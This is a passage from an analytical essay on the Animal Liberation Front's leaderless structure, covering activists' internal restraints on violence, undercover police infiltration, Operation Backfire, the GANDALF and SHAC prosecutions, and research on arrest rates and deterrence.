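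By the mid-2000s activists had been using other names for violence for more than 20 years, but some attackers still used the ALF's, which made denial harder. In 2005 activists claimed an arson attack on a GlaxoSmithKline executive's home in the ALF's name. The next year others did the same with a firebomb meant for a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles. They had left it on the doorstep of a house where her 70-year-old tenant lived. It failed to ignite, but the FBI said it could have killed the people inside.

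### What held activists back

Busher and colleagues wanted to know why militants are usually less violent than they could be. They compared the British animal liberation movement with the British far right of the 1990s and with British and international jihadists. To study the animal activists, they used academic and journalistic accounts, television documentaries, memoirs and movement publications, and interviewed two former activists and an academic expert. They looked for occasions when members had warned against escalation, tried to stop it or criticized it afterwards. They sorted these "internal brakes" into five kinds, according to the reasoning behind them.

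Some restraint was strategic. Lee said at times that he had no moral objection to violence against people but feared it would reduce public support for the movement. Activists also warned one another that a risky act was not "worth it", because they could do little for animals from prison.

Moral restraint came from activists' beliefs about what was right, regardless of what worked. In 1990, the year before he became press officer, Webb wrote in an article that arson endangers life because nobody can check a department store for every mouse and spider. As press officer he followed a policy of never criticizing any action, so he could hardly have published the same article a few years later.

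Activists also held back because of how they saw themselves, which Busher and colleagues call "ego maintenance". Mann remembered standing on the roof of Wickham Laboratories with other raiders and watching the staff. He wrote that the raiders could easily have hurt the staff if they had been the people their enemies described. He was defending his own side, but such stories also taught newer activists how to behave.

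Another restraint was the refusal to treat all opponents as alike. The fifth guideline on the 2009 website also tells activists never to generalize, for example by assuming that everyone in a group is evil. Mann, who was also a hunt saboteur, knew a man from the Holcombe Hunt who told him the dates of its meets by telephone.

Activists' organizational choices helped restrain violence. They did not stockpile weapons, for example, and the magazine *Arkangel*, which Lee had helped to start, gave moderate activists a place to criticize militants' methods.

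CREST, the British research centre that funded the study, says in its summary that escalation beyond the movement's established tactics "has been rare". British intelligence agencies partly fund CREST, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the activists. Animal liberation activists in Britain have never killed anyone, although Busher and colleagues think this was sometimes due to luck. The activists did not kill in retaliation even after two hunt saboteurs and a campaigner against live exports died during protests in the 1990s.

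Escalation is "rare" here as defined by Busher and colleagues, who count an act as escalation only if it goes beyond what activists already do. Arson was an escalation in 1973, and so were attacks on researchers' homes in the early 1980s. Once activists had accepted such methods, using them again no longer counted. A movement could therefore become much more aggressive over 30 years with only a few recorded escalations.

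The study also can't show how well each restraint worked. It was designed to describe restraints, and much of its evidence comes from published criticism, which is easier to find than conversations in which one activist talked another out of an action.

### Which restraints need leaders

Busher and colleagues expected most organizational restraints to be weakest in leaderless movements. A leader can decide not to buy weapons or to settle for a modest goal, and can make others go along. Each ALF cell makes these decisions for itself.

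Activists don't need a leader to hold back from violence for strategic, moral or personal reasons, such as fear of prison or unwillingness to endanger a cleaner. *How the "Internal Brakes" on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2021) adds that activists find it easier to pull out of a violent plan if they can do so without looking cowardly. The ALF's guidelines could help, because someone who is simply frightened can say that the plan breaks the rules.

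Enforcing a rule is harder. Busher and colleagues found plenty of rules in the movement but few examples of people enforcing them, and ordinary activists did so as often as organizers. Readers of the Supporters Group's newsletter accused the Militia of using animals as an excuse to live out its own fantasies. After the Bristol bombs, many people wrote to movement magazines in disgust, and nobody used that type of explosive again, although activists kept setting fires. The letters may have helped, but if the bombers were outsiders, as some activists believed, they probably would not have cared what readers thought.

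The clearest punishment came from the Supporters Group. In 1995 activists petrol-bombed the White Hart, a pub in Henfield where two exporters of live animals drank, while the landlord's family were in the flat upstairs. After a long argument, the Group's members narrowly voted to give the defendants moral support but no money. The Group could do this without a commander because it was a public body with funds and a way to vote, but it could punish only people the police had already caught.

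Having leaders would not necessarily have done more to limit violence. The British National Party, the far-right party in the study, had the power to expel people, and it banned Combat 18, a violent group it had set up to protect its own events. Combat 18 then became more violent, as moderates in the party lost what influence they had over it.

Activists who know one another can sometimes prevent violence by asking for restraint. After a hunt saboteur named Mike Hill died in 1991, other saboteurs attacked the home of the driver of the vehicle he had fallen from, and police made many arrests. Two years later Tom Worby, who was 15, died under a huntsman's truck. Many saboteurs wanted revenge, but those who lived nearby asked for calm because hunt supporters would retaliate against them. No saboteurs took revenge. They worked openly and in groups, so the people who would suffer from revenge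 could speak to those considering it.

ALF cells keep apart for safety, which makes such conversations less likely. Militants told Henshaw that they trusted one another implicitly and no longer took part in local animal rights groups. Busher and colleagues found that activists who turned to greater violence had usually become isolated from the wider movement. Horne and Aujla each worked largely alone, so neither had companions who could refuse to go along.

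## How police and prosecutors got in

Most people who acted as the ALF worked with partners, and many also had friends in lawful animal rights groups. Police got into cells through both. Activists who work alone avoid the risk of informers, but they also have nobody to talk them out of building a bomb. When police could not find the people who had carried out a raid, prosecutors sometimes charged the people who had written about it.

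### Officers in the open groups

From 1968 to 2008 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, ran a secret unit called the Special Demonstration Squad, whose officers lived as activists for years at a time. They could not apply to join the ALF, which had no meetings, so they went instead to the open meetings of London Greenpeace, a small anarchist group unconnected with the international organization, and London Animal Action, which picketed fur shops. There they offered people lifts in their vans and volunteered for dull jobs.

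Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Report, 14 October 2024* (2024) summarizes what the Undercover Policing Inquiry's lawyers said about the officers who spied on activists in the 1980s and 1990s. Several of the officers won a good deal of trust from the activists.

| Officer | Years undercover | Open group | Role in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Lambert ("Bob Robinson") | 1984–1989 | London Greenpeace | Helped write its best-known leaflet |
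| John Dines ("John Barker") | 1987–1991 | London Greenpeace | Could sign for a bank account |
| Andy Coles ("Andy Davey") | 1991–1995 | London Animal Rights Coalition | Helped found it |
| "Matt Rayner" | 1992–1996 | London Animal Action | Could sign for a bank account |
| "Christine Green" | 1994–1999 | London Animal Action | Could sign for a bank account and had an office key |

Green also helped edit London Animal Action's newsletter, which gave her the group's mailing list, according to Powerbase's *Christine Green (alias)*, a profile by researchers who investigate spying on activists. Another officer, using the name Dave Evans, spied on the group from 1998 to 2005, according to The Justice Gap's *The uncertain future of the Spycops inquiry* (October 2026). So the group had at least one undercover officer in it from its founding in 1994 until 2005.

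Paul Gravett, who helped to run several of these groups, told the inquiry about a list of six people with key jobs at a London Greenpeace event, according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Content tagged with "Christine Green"*. Two of the six were spies, one of them working for McDonald's, and another two were in relationships with spies. The remaining two were Gravett and one other activist.

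None of this was yet infiltration of the ALF. Gravett said that one of his groups let people discuss only lawful or "low-level unlawful" protest at its meetings, because strangers often came. People who wanted to do more were supposed to discuss it elsewhere with friends they trusted. That kept plans from newcomers, but it did little against an officer who had years to become a trusted friend.

Some officers used sexual relationships. Dines has said he used his with the activist Helen Steel to keep his cover and gather intelligence. David Barr, the inquiry's counsel, said such deception was not justified, so the inquiry would not examine the question.

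Suspicion sometimes kept infiltrators out of a group. Hunt saboteurs in Brixton never trusted Green enough to take her along, so she joined a group in west London instead.

### Bob Lambert and the Debenhams fires

Barr described the ALF as Lambert's "ultimate target", with London Greenpeace as his way in. In July 1987 activists left incendiary devices in three Debenhams department stores because the company sold fur. News Sniffer's copy of a news report, *Undercover police spy accused of encouraging activist to crime*, credits Lambert with the intelligence that led to the convictions of activists Geoff Sheppard and Andrew Clarke.

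Sheppard and Gravett say that Lambert was one of the cell's few members and planted the device in the Harrow store himself. Mike Chitty, another undercover officer, reportedly told police investigators he believed Lambert had led the cell. Lambert denies it and says he did not know about the attack in advance. If that is true, he must have found out afterwards who was responsible, presumably from people who trusted him. On either account, the police relied on personal trust, and the cell's separation from other cells did not protect Sheppard and Clarke.

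Sheppard went to prison again in 1995, this time for seven years. He accuses Rayner of encouraging him to shoot a researcher who experimented on animals, and of offering to drive. By then Lambert was running the squad's operations and supervising Rayner. Sheppard had returned to a circle of activists that the police already knew well, so Rayner did not have to find him.

Convictions obtained this way can be quashed decades later. Chris Baillie told the inquiry that in the 1980s Lambert drove him to a butcher's shop, where somebody else threw a brick through the window. A court convicted Baillie of criminal damage without knowing that the driver was a police officer. Sir John Mitting, who chairs the inquiry, concluded that the conviction was unsafe. *Historic conviction for criminal damage quashed on appeal*, a notice from Baillie's barristers at Garden Court Chambers, reports that a judge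 at Kingston Crown Court extended the time limit for his appeal by 40 years and then quashed the conviction. In October 2024 Sheppard and Clarke were also appealing against their Debenhams convictions because of Lambert's alleged part in the attacks and the prosecution's silence about him.

### Christine Green and the mink

Green appeared at a picket of a London fur shop in late 1994 and said she had been passing by. Over the next few years she moved from demonstrations to taking animals. After one protest she let activists use her van to carry hens from a farm. On the night of 8 August 1998 she took part in a raid on Crow Hill Farm at Ringwood, Hampshire. Activists released up to 6,000 mink and claimed the raid for the ALF.

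Green's managers had approved her part in freeing the mink, possibly up to the rank of detective chief superintendent. They did not tell Hampshire police, who carried out a long investigation and charged nobody. *Scotland Yard apologises to Hampshire force after undercover officer helped free mink* (Agerholm, 2018) reports that people killed many of the mink to protect pets and livestock. Hampshire police learned about Green only in 2014, and the Metropolitan Police publicly apologized to them in February 2018. By then it was too late to prosecute anyone. Prosecutors had decided in 2016 that there was not enough evidence for a realistic prospect of convicting Green.

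The Metropolitan Police said the squad had let the raid go ahead "in the interests of preventing more serious crime in the longer term". The squad may also have wanted to protect its officer's cover. Arresting the other raiders would have made them wonder who had talked, and they would probably have had few people to suspect. Barr told the inquiry that the squad's first interest was to keep court cases from interrupting its deployments. A small cell therefore has some protection even after an officer gets into it, because the police can't easily use what the officer knows without exposing the officer.

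### Was Webb right about infiltration?

Webb's claim that nobody could effectively infiltrate the ALF was wrong about individual cells. Lambert's information helped to put two activists in prison, and Green went on the Ringwood raid. The membership rule was no obstacle, because it covers only what people do. Green took part in the raid and a friend remembered her as a vegan, so under the published wording she was as entitled to use the ALF's name as anyone else there.

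Webb was closer to the truth about the ALF as a whole, because an officer in one cell had no way to reach cells whose members she had never met. In 1996, after the squad had spied on animal rights activists for more than a decade, Rayner reported that Britain had only "about 20" committed ALF extremists. Twenty people could hardly have carried out the 15 to 20 actions a night that Webb estimated. Webb's estimate was probably too high, but Rayner may also have left out people who only broke windows, or missed people because the squad met only activists who went to open groups or had friends there. He would never have met a couple who kept away from the movement and occasionally took some hens.

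For the same reason, we can't tell from the known cases what share of ALF cells the police reached. The Undercover Policing Inquiry also hasn't ruled on Lambert or Green. Its *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023) stops at 1982, before either went undercover. The inquiry finished its open hearings on the squad in September 2026. It expects closing statements in February 2027 and an interim report later that year, according to *Undercover Policing Inquiry* (2026), an update from Hodge Jones & Allen, a law firm that represents many of the people spied on. But the Home Office began consulting on the inquiry's future in the summer of 2026, so the inquiry may not be able to finish its work.

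### Operation Backfire and the Family

American investigators reached the country's best-known cell through an informer. In Operation Backfire, the FBI investigated a series of fires in the western United States. The roughly 20 people responsible, most of them connected with Eugene, Oregon, became known as the Family. From 1996 to 2001 they carried out 20 arsons and did about $40 million in damage to targets including ranger stations, meat plants and a ski resort in Colorado. They claimed some of the fires as the ELF and others as the ALF. The Californian broadcaster KION reports more than 40 criminal acts between 1995 and 2001, which must include lesser crimes.

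For years investigators made little progress. They searched the home of Craig Rosebraugh, the ELF's spokesman, and summoned him before grand juries, but he could not identify people he didn't know. In this respect, separating the public side from the clandestine side worked as activists intended. By the end of 2001 the Family had stopped setting fires, and its members later scattered across the country.

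Then investigators turned to Jacob Ferguson, a heroin user in Eugene who had taken part in at least a dozen of the arsons. By 2004 he was cooperating. He wore a hidden recorder, travelled to meet his old partners and got them talking about the fires. The recordings mattered because a jury might well have doubted the word of an addict who had set many of the fires himself.

In December 2005 agents arrested the first suspects in several states. One of them, William Rodgers, killed himself in jail two weeks later. Others soon began to cooperate, and they could confirm Ferguson's account and describe fires where he had not been present. Prosecutors filed their main indictment on 19 January 2006, according to *Statement from CLDC Executive Director Lauren Regan* (Regan, 2022), a comment from a lawyer who defends activists. Some defendants faced life in prison if they lost at trial. By the end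 of 2006, ten people had pleaded guilty in Oregon. Four of them had negotiated terms that let them admit their own actions without naming anyone else. In 2007 a judge sentenced the ten to between about three and 13 years. Ferguson received probation.

### Why repeated work exposed the Family

Different members of the Family came together for different fires, so each new fire could link people who had not worked together before.

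Suppose 16 people carry out 20 arsons in teams of four, chosen at random each time. Someone who takes part in ten of them works with three of the other 15 people each time. The chance of never working with a particular person is (12/15)¹⁰, or about 11%, so on average that activist could identify about 13 of the other 15. If 20 teams that didn't know each other each set one fire instead, an informer could identify only three people, and the other 19 fires would remain unsolved.

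The real teams were not random, and they varied in size. But the Family also held training meetings, which members called the Book Club, and these introduced people who might not have met otherwise. A group that plans to continue for years and wants to improve needs such meetings more than a group that sets one fire.

Setting many fires also gave members more reason to talk. Someone who has set a dozen may have to choose between cooperating and spending most of a lifetime in prison, while someone who has set only one can hope for a fairly short sentence. The repeat arsonist also has much more to offer prosecutors. Members of the Family were still vulnerable after they stopped setting fires. Ferguson began recording his former partners about three years after the last one, and they still trusted him because of what they had done together.

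Prosecutors were still dealing with the case in 2022. Joseph Dibee had left the country around the time of the first arrests, and the authorities caught him in Cuba in 2018. On 21 April 2022 he pleaded guilty to arson and conspiracy to commit arson in Oregon, and to a second arson conspiracy in California. The US Department of Justice's *Pacific Northwest Environmental Extremist and Arsonist Pleads Guilty* says the plea also settled his case in Washington State. The charges involved an Oregon slaughterhouse that burned in 1997 and a government corral for wild horses that the group tried to destroy in 2001. The Columbian's *Pacific Northwest environmental extremist, arsonist pleads guilty in federal court* reports that he had at least 15 associates.

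Operation Backfire therefore destroyed the Family almost completely, though one suspect, Josephine Overaker, had still not been caught when Dibee pleaded guilty. The operation threatened ALF cells elsewhere much less.

### Lee and the charge of conspiracy

Police could find people on the public side without an informer, because those people signed articles and gave interviews. Prosecutors had to connect them with crimes that other people had committed.

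Prosecutors charged Lee with conspiracy. At Sheffield Crown Court in early 1987, they had to persuade the jury that he had agreed with others that the crimes should happen, but they did not have to place him at the scene of a fire. His articles were evidence of what he wanted, and being the ALF's best-known spokesman made it easier to present him as its leader. Lee served about six years and eight months of his ten-year sentence.

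A conspiracy charge makes leaderlessness harder to use as a defence. Two people can conspire without either giving the other orders, so the jury could convict Lee even if it did not believe he was anybody's "General". But a conspiracy requires an agreement, and a writer whose readers are strangers has not agreed anything with them.

### The editors' trial of 1997

Prosecutors found a way round that difficulty ten years later. *Green Anarchist*, a small radical newspaper, and the ALF Supporters Group's newsletter both printed lists of recent sabotage. After several police raids, prosecutors charged six people with conspiring to incite "persons unknown" to commit criminal damage. Campaigners called the case GANDALF, from *Green Anarchist* and ALF.

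Prosecutors now had to prove that the publishers had agreed among themselves to encourage their readers to break the law. They did not have to find a reader who had done so, because incitement was a crime in English law even if nobody acted on it. The charge referred to "persons unknown", so being unable to connect the writers to particular raiders did not leave a gap in the evidence.

The trial took place at Portsmouth Crown Court in the autumn of 1997. The jury convicted three men who had worked on *Green Anarchist*, Steve Booth, Saxon Wood and Noel Molland, and the judge sentenced each to three years. It acquitted Simon Russell, the editor of the Supporters Group's newsletter. Webb was among the six but did not stand trial with the others and was never convicted of the charge. The Court of Appeal released the three men on bail in March 1998, after about four and a half months in prison,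 and later quashed their convictions.

Dines, an undercover officer, may have published similar material. In 1989 he reported to his managers that Gravett and others were preparing *Business as Usual*, a booklet that listed direct actions for many causes. According to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, it was going to contain more incitement than anything the Supporters Group had printed. Gravett told the inquiry that the booklet was Dines's "brainchild". Dines says he only supplied some press cuttings. If Gravett is right, a police officer was producing lists of sabotage eight years before a court jailed three men in a case about such lists.

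### SHAC's organization

Prosecutors had much more to use against Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC). Its founders, Greg Avery, Heather Nicholson and Natasha Dellemagne, ran an office, a website and a newsletter. They wanted to cut Huntingdon Life Sciences off from the companies it relied on, including banks, insurers, suppliers and customers. Animal testing was Huntingdon's business, so it could not simply stop, but an insurer would lose very little by dropping one client.

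The organizers published the names of these companies and asked supporters to write, telephone and protest. Local groups picketed offices and directors' homes. At night, other people smashed windows, damaged cars and sent threats, and the website reported these actions along with the lawful ones. When a company gave in, the organizers announced it and supporters moved on to another. Someone who had never met the organizers could therefore find out whom to attack and when to stop.

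This was more coordination than the ALF's press offices provided, since they only published claims after the event.

### The American SHAC trial

SHAC's American branch was a registered corporation. In March 2006 a federal jury in Trenton, New Jersey, convicted it and six activists, including its president, Kevin Kjonaas. The main charge was conspiracy to violate the Animal Enterprise Protection Act, a law against physically disrupting businesses that use animals. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendants had agreed to cause such disruption, but not that any of them had personally carried it out. Some of the six also faced charges of stalking or telephone harassment. The six activists received sentences ranging from a year and a day to six years.

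The defendants appealed, arguing that the Constitution protected what they had published. In *United States v. Fullmer* (2009), the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld all the convictions, with one of the three judges dissenting in part. The court accepted that much of the website was protected speech, including statements approving of past vandalism. But the organizers had also announced "electronic sit-ins", in which supporters tried to overload the computers of Huntingdon and its business partners. The court treated this as incitement because the organizers had told people to break the law at a set time. It also found that some postings were threats, since the people named in them knew what had happened to earlier targets. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2011.

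The timetable mattered because American law protects general advocacy of crime, but not incitement to a crime that is both imminent and likely. A report that somebody released mink last month falls well short of incitement, even if a reader then releases more. For the conspiracy charge, the court could also consider lawful statements as evidence of what the defendants had agreed to do, so an article that is legal to publish may still help convict its writer.

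### The British SHAC trials

British prosecutors charged the defendants with conspiracy to blackmail and had to prove that they had agreed to make unjustified demands backed by menaces. After large police raids in May 2007, three organizers pleaded guilty and a jury at Winchester Crown Court convicted four more people. In January 2009 the judge sentenced the seven to between four and 11 years, and Nicholson received the longest sentence. Further convictions followed in 2010 and 2014.

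SHAC's organizers had always denied any part in the attacks. The prosecution pointed out that when a company told SHAC it had dropped Huntingdon, the website announced the news and the attacks generally stopped. A jury could reasonably conclude from this that the people who ran the website had some influence over the attackers.

SHAC's organizers offered companies a way to end the attacks, and that offer helped convict them. Prosecutors had no such evidence against the ALF, because nobody could promise to call off attacks on its behalf. The British SHAC convictions still stood when the remaining organizers closed the campaign in August 2014.

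## How much the structure explains the movement's survival

People were still using the ALF's name twelve years after SHAC ended. Whether the ALF's lack of leaders explains the difference depends partly on what survival means. A leaderless structure might help individual activists stay out of prison, keep the name in use after police catch some of them, or help the movement get what it wants, and it could do one of these without doing the others.

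### How often police caught someone

Nobody knows the arrest rate for ALF actions as a whole, because many minor ones, such as breaking windows, are never recorded. *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013) gives a figure for the most serious American attacks. The researchers, who worked for START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, searched databases, court records, press reports and activists' own claims for every arson and bombing by people affiliated with the ALF or the ELF between 1995 and 2010. They found 239 attacks, 45% of them connected with animal rights. Police arrested at least one person in only about 34% of cases.

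Leader and Probst (2003) argued in *The Earth Liberation Front and Environmental Terrorism* that the culprits were hard to identify and prosecute because they had no visible organization. But arson is hard to solve whoever commits it. Police usually clear about a fifth of reported arsons, according to the FBI's national figures, so investigators did somewhat better against the ALF and ELF than against arsonists in general. The comparison is rough, since federal agents put far more work into these cases and had years to solve them. Still, it suggests that the structure did not make arsonists unusually safe.

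The investigation of the Family also raises the overall arrest rate. The Family carried out more than 20 of the 239 attacks. If we exclude 20 of them and assume that police solved all 20, the arrest rate for the rest is about 28%.

Police were significantly less likely to make an arrest after an ALF attack than after an ELF one. Also, 48% of ALF attacks had no connection with any other attack, compared with 32% of ELF attacks. We would expect this pattern if working separately protects people from arrest. But Operation Backfire could have produced much the same pattern by itself, because it solved a large group of connected fires, many of which the Family had claimed in the ELF's name.

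Courts convicted 59 people for these attacks, 32 of them for a single attack and seven for at least seven attacks each. Counting each person once per attack gives 147 entries, and those seven people account for 65 of them, or 44%. Repeat attackers probably do run a greater risk of being caught, but these data can't establish that because they cover only convicted people and omit anyone who set one fire and got away with it.

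Chermak and colleagues also found that all the repeat attackers had joined through someone they knew, while most one-time attackers had decided on their own or found the movement online. This would be good evidence that a name anyone can use lets strangers start without a recruiter, but the percentages seem to come from only 12 cases, split seven and five between the two groups.

Few of the attackers had a public record of activism. Only about 6% of the entries mention attendance at a protest for the cause. Chermak and colleagues relied on published material, which could easily omit such attendance. But if the figure is roughly right, an officer who joined an open group, as the London police did, would rarely have met the attackers.

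### Whether the actions stopped

In the United States, the yearly number of arsons and bombings rose until 2001 and dropped to nine in 2002, the year after the Family, the country's most productive group, stopped. It then jumped to 28 in 2003, the highest number in the period. Other people had evidently carried on without the Family.

Some of that jump may come from the way Chermak and colleagues counted attacks. They recorded the burning of eight vehicles at a California car dealership in 2004 as eight attacks. A few nights of heavy damage could therefore make it look as if the movement had revived that year.

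The recovery did not last. The number fell sharply in 2006 and was still low in 2010. In *Examining Extremism*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Grace Hwang counted 82 attacks and plots by American animal rights activists between January 1994 and January 2021. Only two came after 2015, and she described the threat as historically low. Of the incidents she counted, 87% involved explosives or incendiaries. She left out vandalism and other crimes that did not meet her definition of terrorism, so her count is very little help in tracking minor sabotage such as glued locks.

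The same seems to have happened in Britain. Understanding Animal Research's *Animal Rights Extremism* describes a rapid decline since 2008, with scientists hearing of an occasional threat or some graffiti but no large-scale damage. The organization speaks for researchers, who would be among the first to notice if the attacks had continued.

People still raid farms, though. Intruders released mink in Iowa in 2025 and in Oregon and Idaho in 2026, and the North American press office was still publishing claims of responsibility in the autumn of 2026. It is unclear whether anyone claimed the Oregon raid, which makes it harder to say how many of these raids belong to the ALF.

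The ALF has survived in the sense that its name is still available to use and people still carry out the kind of action associated with it. But the arson and large laboratory raids of the 1980s and 1990s have mostly stopped, at least in Britain and the United States.

### Whether arrests and new laws reduced the attacks

If the structure protected the movement as well as Webb believed, arrests and harsher laws should have made little difference. Most research on this uses the Eco-Incidents Database, a list of illegal acts committed in the United States on behalf of animals or the environment. Its compilers took many cases from opponents of the movement, such as the fur trade, and checked them against public sources.

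Carson (2014), in *Counterterrorism and Radical Eco-Groups*, used a series hazard model of 1,068 incidents from 1970 to 2007 to test whether the hazard of another incident changed after each of four federal laws. The hazard is the chance that the next incident will happen now, given that it has not happened yet. A lower hazard means longer gaps between incidents.

The Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act, which Congress passed in November 2006, increased the penalties for interfering with businesses and laboratories that use animals. Afterwards the hazard of any incident was 47% lower, and the hazard of incidents concerned only with animals was 52% lower. If incidents had been happening every ten days on average, a 47% lower hazard would mean one about every 19 days. Neither the Animal Enterprise Protection Act of 1992, under which prosecutors later charged SHAC's American organizers, nor a general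 anti-terrorism law of 1996 had a significant effect. After a 1988 law against driving spikes into trees to stop loggers, purely environmental incidents became less likely and animal-related ones more likely.

The 2006 Act probably gets too much credit for the decline. The data stop about 13 months after Congress passed it, and the Operation Backfire arrests and the American SHAC convictions had come shortly before. Chermak and colleagues' figures had already fallen sharply in 2006, when the Act was in force for only the last five weeks. CSIS, too, credits the Act, along with FBI investigations that made activists more willing to inform on one another, but it also reports that attacks had dropped sharply by 2004.

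The findings also depend on the method. Carson (2010), in *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups*, had earlier analyzed 1,056 incidents in two ways. A hazard model showed a lower risk of attack after new laws, but monthly and quarterly counts showed more incidents after the laws than before. Carson also interviewed 25 activists and concluded that they do weigh legal risks. The interviews suggest that prison worries activists, but the statistical result is weak evidence that a particular law worked, because it reverses with the method.

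Carson, Dugan and Yang (2019), in *A Comprehensive Application of Rational Choice Theory*, tried to separate the effect of the likelihood of punishment from that of its severity. They compared monthly totals of 965 incidents from 1989 to 2011 with federal government actions, using a regression model for counts and Granger tests, which check whether changes in one series help to predict later changes in another. Laws that increased sentences had no detectable effect. Prominent prosecutions and police operations did seem to have one, since each additional one was associated with a 38% lower rate of incidents.

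This agrees with a common finding in criminology that the chance of punishment deters people more than its length. However, the 38% depends on only six cases and operations, five of them between 2004 and 2010, so anything else that discouraged activists in those years could look like an effect of prosecution. After 2008 the data include only terrorist attacks, because the main supplier of records on lesser crimes stopped releasing them. When Carson and colleagues left out the other government actions and compared only the prosecutions with the incidents, the result was not statistically significant. They accept that they cannot prove cause and effect.

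Their finding about sentencing laws also seems to contradict Carson's result for the 2006 Act. This is probably because they added up six laws as though each had the same effect, which could hide a strong effect from one law if the other five had weak ones.

Yang and Jen (2017), in *An Evaluation of Displacement and Diffusion Effects on Eco-Terrorist Activities After Police*, compared the places where police had intervened with neighbouring areas after Operation Backfire. They found that attacks had not moved to the neighbouring areas, which seemed to benefit from the intervention too. Safer-Lichtenstein (2017), in *An Explicit Consideration of Unintended Consequences from Counterterrorism Policy*, found no sign that activists had switched from terrorism to lesser offences, and some government actions seemed to reduce those offences as well.

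The Family's fires had stopped four years before the Operation Backfire arrests, so the operation could not have ended them, although Carson and colleagues also cite a case study suggesting that it might have made the group disband. If the operation reduced attacks, it must have done so mostly by deterring other people.

That would be a weakness in the structure, because separate cells can limit how far an investigation spreads without making activists less afraid of prison. An arrest in Oregon may give the police no route to a cell in another state, but activists there who learn from the news what to attack will also learn from it what sentences others received.

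### Other reasons the name has lasted

The ALF might have lasted even with a different structure, because its targets are easy to reach. Of its American arsons and bombings between 1995 and 2010, 30% hit meat and other food plants, 21% universities, 17% fur and leather businesses and 10% fast food restaurants. No police force could guard all of these. Few fur farms are left in the United States, but intruders still get into them, so even a small number of targets can be hard to protect if their owners can't afford to watch them every night.

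Most of the actions also need little skill. Major vandalism, arson, bomb threats and firebombings made up only 8% of the incidents in a government report, according to *Federal report highlights animal rights terrorism*, a summary by NAIA, an American group that opposes the animal rights movement. Carson and colleagues classed about four-fifths of their 965 incidents as ordinary crime rather than terrorism.

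A leaderless movement depends on easy targets and simple methods, so these are partly tied to the structure. Two strangers can quickly start acting as the ALF only if they already know how to do something like open a hen house. A cause that needed forged passports or trained engineers could copy the ALF's guidelines exactly and still get very few actions. The structure may have helped people take advantage of easy targets and simple methods, but it did not create them.

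The scarcity of injuries may have helped too, since police usually put more officers on a killing than on property damage. None of the 239 arsons and bombings killed anyone, and Carson and colleagues mention only one suspected killing and a handful of injuries by American animal and environmental activists in 37 years. But the lack of injuries did not always keep police attention low. In May 2005 federal officials called these activists one of the most serious terrorism threats to the country, and London's undercover officers had spent two decades among such activists in Britain. Low police priority is a much better explanation for unpunished vandalism than for unpunished arson.

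Public sympathy may have brought in volunteers, donations and homes for rescued animals. If so, losing it should have weakened the movement. Understanding Animal Research believes that the extremism of the early 2000s caused a public backlash that made illegal action unpopular even with very committed activists. But the British government was also sending more than a dozen activists to prison around then, so the decline alone cannot show whether the backlash or the imprisonments mattered more.

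Finally, the structure might help a movement last by sparing people from having to settle their disagreements. Joosse argues this, and objects to the common assumption that leaderless resistance is mainly a defence against detection and infiltration. If he is right, the ALF's structure could have prevented a damaging split even in years when it did little to prevent arrests.

### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

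The ALF remained leaderless as its attacks went from frequent to rare, so its structure cannot explain the change. To measure how much the structure contributes, researchers would need to compare groups with similar aims, targets and methods but different structures, and there have been only a few rough matches.

Two arrests more or less stopped the Band of Mercy in 1974, whereas the ALF recovered after the courts jailed Lee and others in the 1980s. The groups chose similar targets and shared some members. But the Band had only about six members, while the ALF involved far more people by the 1980s, and a large movement with leaders might also have recovered from losing a few of them.

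SHAC and the ALF are closer in time and shared many supporters. SHAC had organizers and ended, while the ALF had none and continued. But they differed in other ways too. SHAC's organizers worked openly, so prosecutors would have had plenty of evidence against them however they had structured their campaign.

Hsu and Low (2010), in *The Leaderless Social Movement Organization*, write that Louis Beam failed to spread leaderless resistance among white separatists, although he had written the best-known essay on it. If they are right, the idea alone is not enough to make a movement adopt the structure.

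Hsu and Low, two American officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, asked when leaderless groups are effective. They thought every organization has leaders, so they called a group leaderless if its leaders gave little direction to its operations, even if they inspired people. They looked for an answer in political conditions, using two borrowed measures of a state's power, breadth (how much of its territory it actually governs) and depth (how far it controls people's lives). They chose six cases, two for each kind of political setting.

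| Political opportunities | Activist group | Islamist group |
|---|---|---|
| Broad and deep | ELF in the United States | Gamaat Islamiyah in Egypt |
| Broad and shallow | ALF in Mexico | Lashkar-i-Taiba in India |
| Narrow and shallow | SHAC in Canada | Jemaah Islamiyah in Indonesia |

They judged each group by seven signs of success, which they adapted from a study of two local animal rights campaigns. The first four were whether the group had acted against its target, won recognition from it, been consulted by it or obtained a promise from it. The other three were whether the target had changed its behaviour, whether it had met the demands exactly, and whether the group had achieved its overall goal.

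People can disagree about whether the ALF works depending on which of these signs they use. Any ALF cell that breaks a window has acted against its target. But no laboratory can consult the ALF, because nobody can speak for it, so a leaderless group is almost bound to do badly when judged by whether its targets consult it.

Six cases, two in each setting, are too few to settle much, because one unusual group could change the result. Egypt and the United States share a category, although one was an authoritarian state and the other a democracy. The Islamist groups also killed people while the activists did not, so any difference in results could come from the violence or the ideology instead of the political setting. SHAC is a doubtful example of a leaderless group, because Garfinkel thought it owed its success to "a great deal of organization and coordination".

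### "Unstoppable power" or an "admission of failure"

In *The Starfish and the Spider*, a 2006 business bestseller, Ori Brafman and Rod Beckstrom praised "the unstoppable power of leaderless organizations". Their title comes from the idea that a starfish can regrow a lost arm, while a spider dies if it loses its head. Their examples include Wikipedia and Alcoholics Anonymous. They also thought al-Qaeda became powerful because Osama bin Laden never led it in the traditional way.

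Garfinkel had taken nearly the opposite view three years earlier. He thought a movement's adoption of leaderless resistance should count as "an admission of failure", and often as a last attempt to keep a struggle alive against an overwhelming opponent. He argued that politics requires people to organize and make decisions, and that leaderless resistance provides no way to do either.

Brafman and Beckstrom disagree with Garfinkel less than their language suggests. They were mainly interested in what makes a group hard to destroy, and Garfinkel in what lets it bring about political change. A group can be hard to destroy and still be ineffective. Hsu and Low point out that terrorist organizations do not become more dangerous by becoming harder to target.

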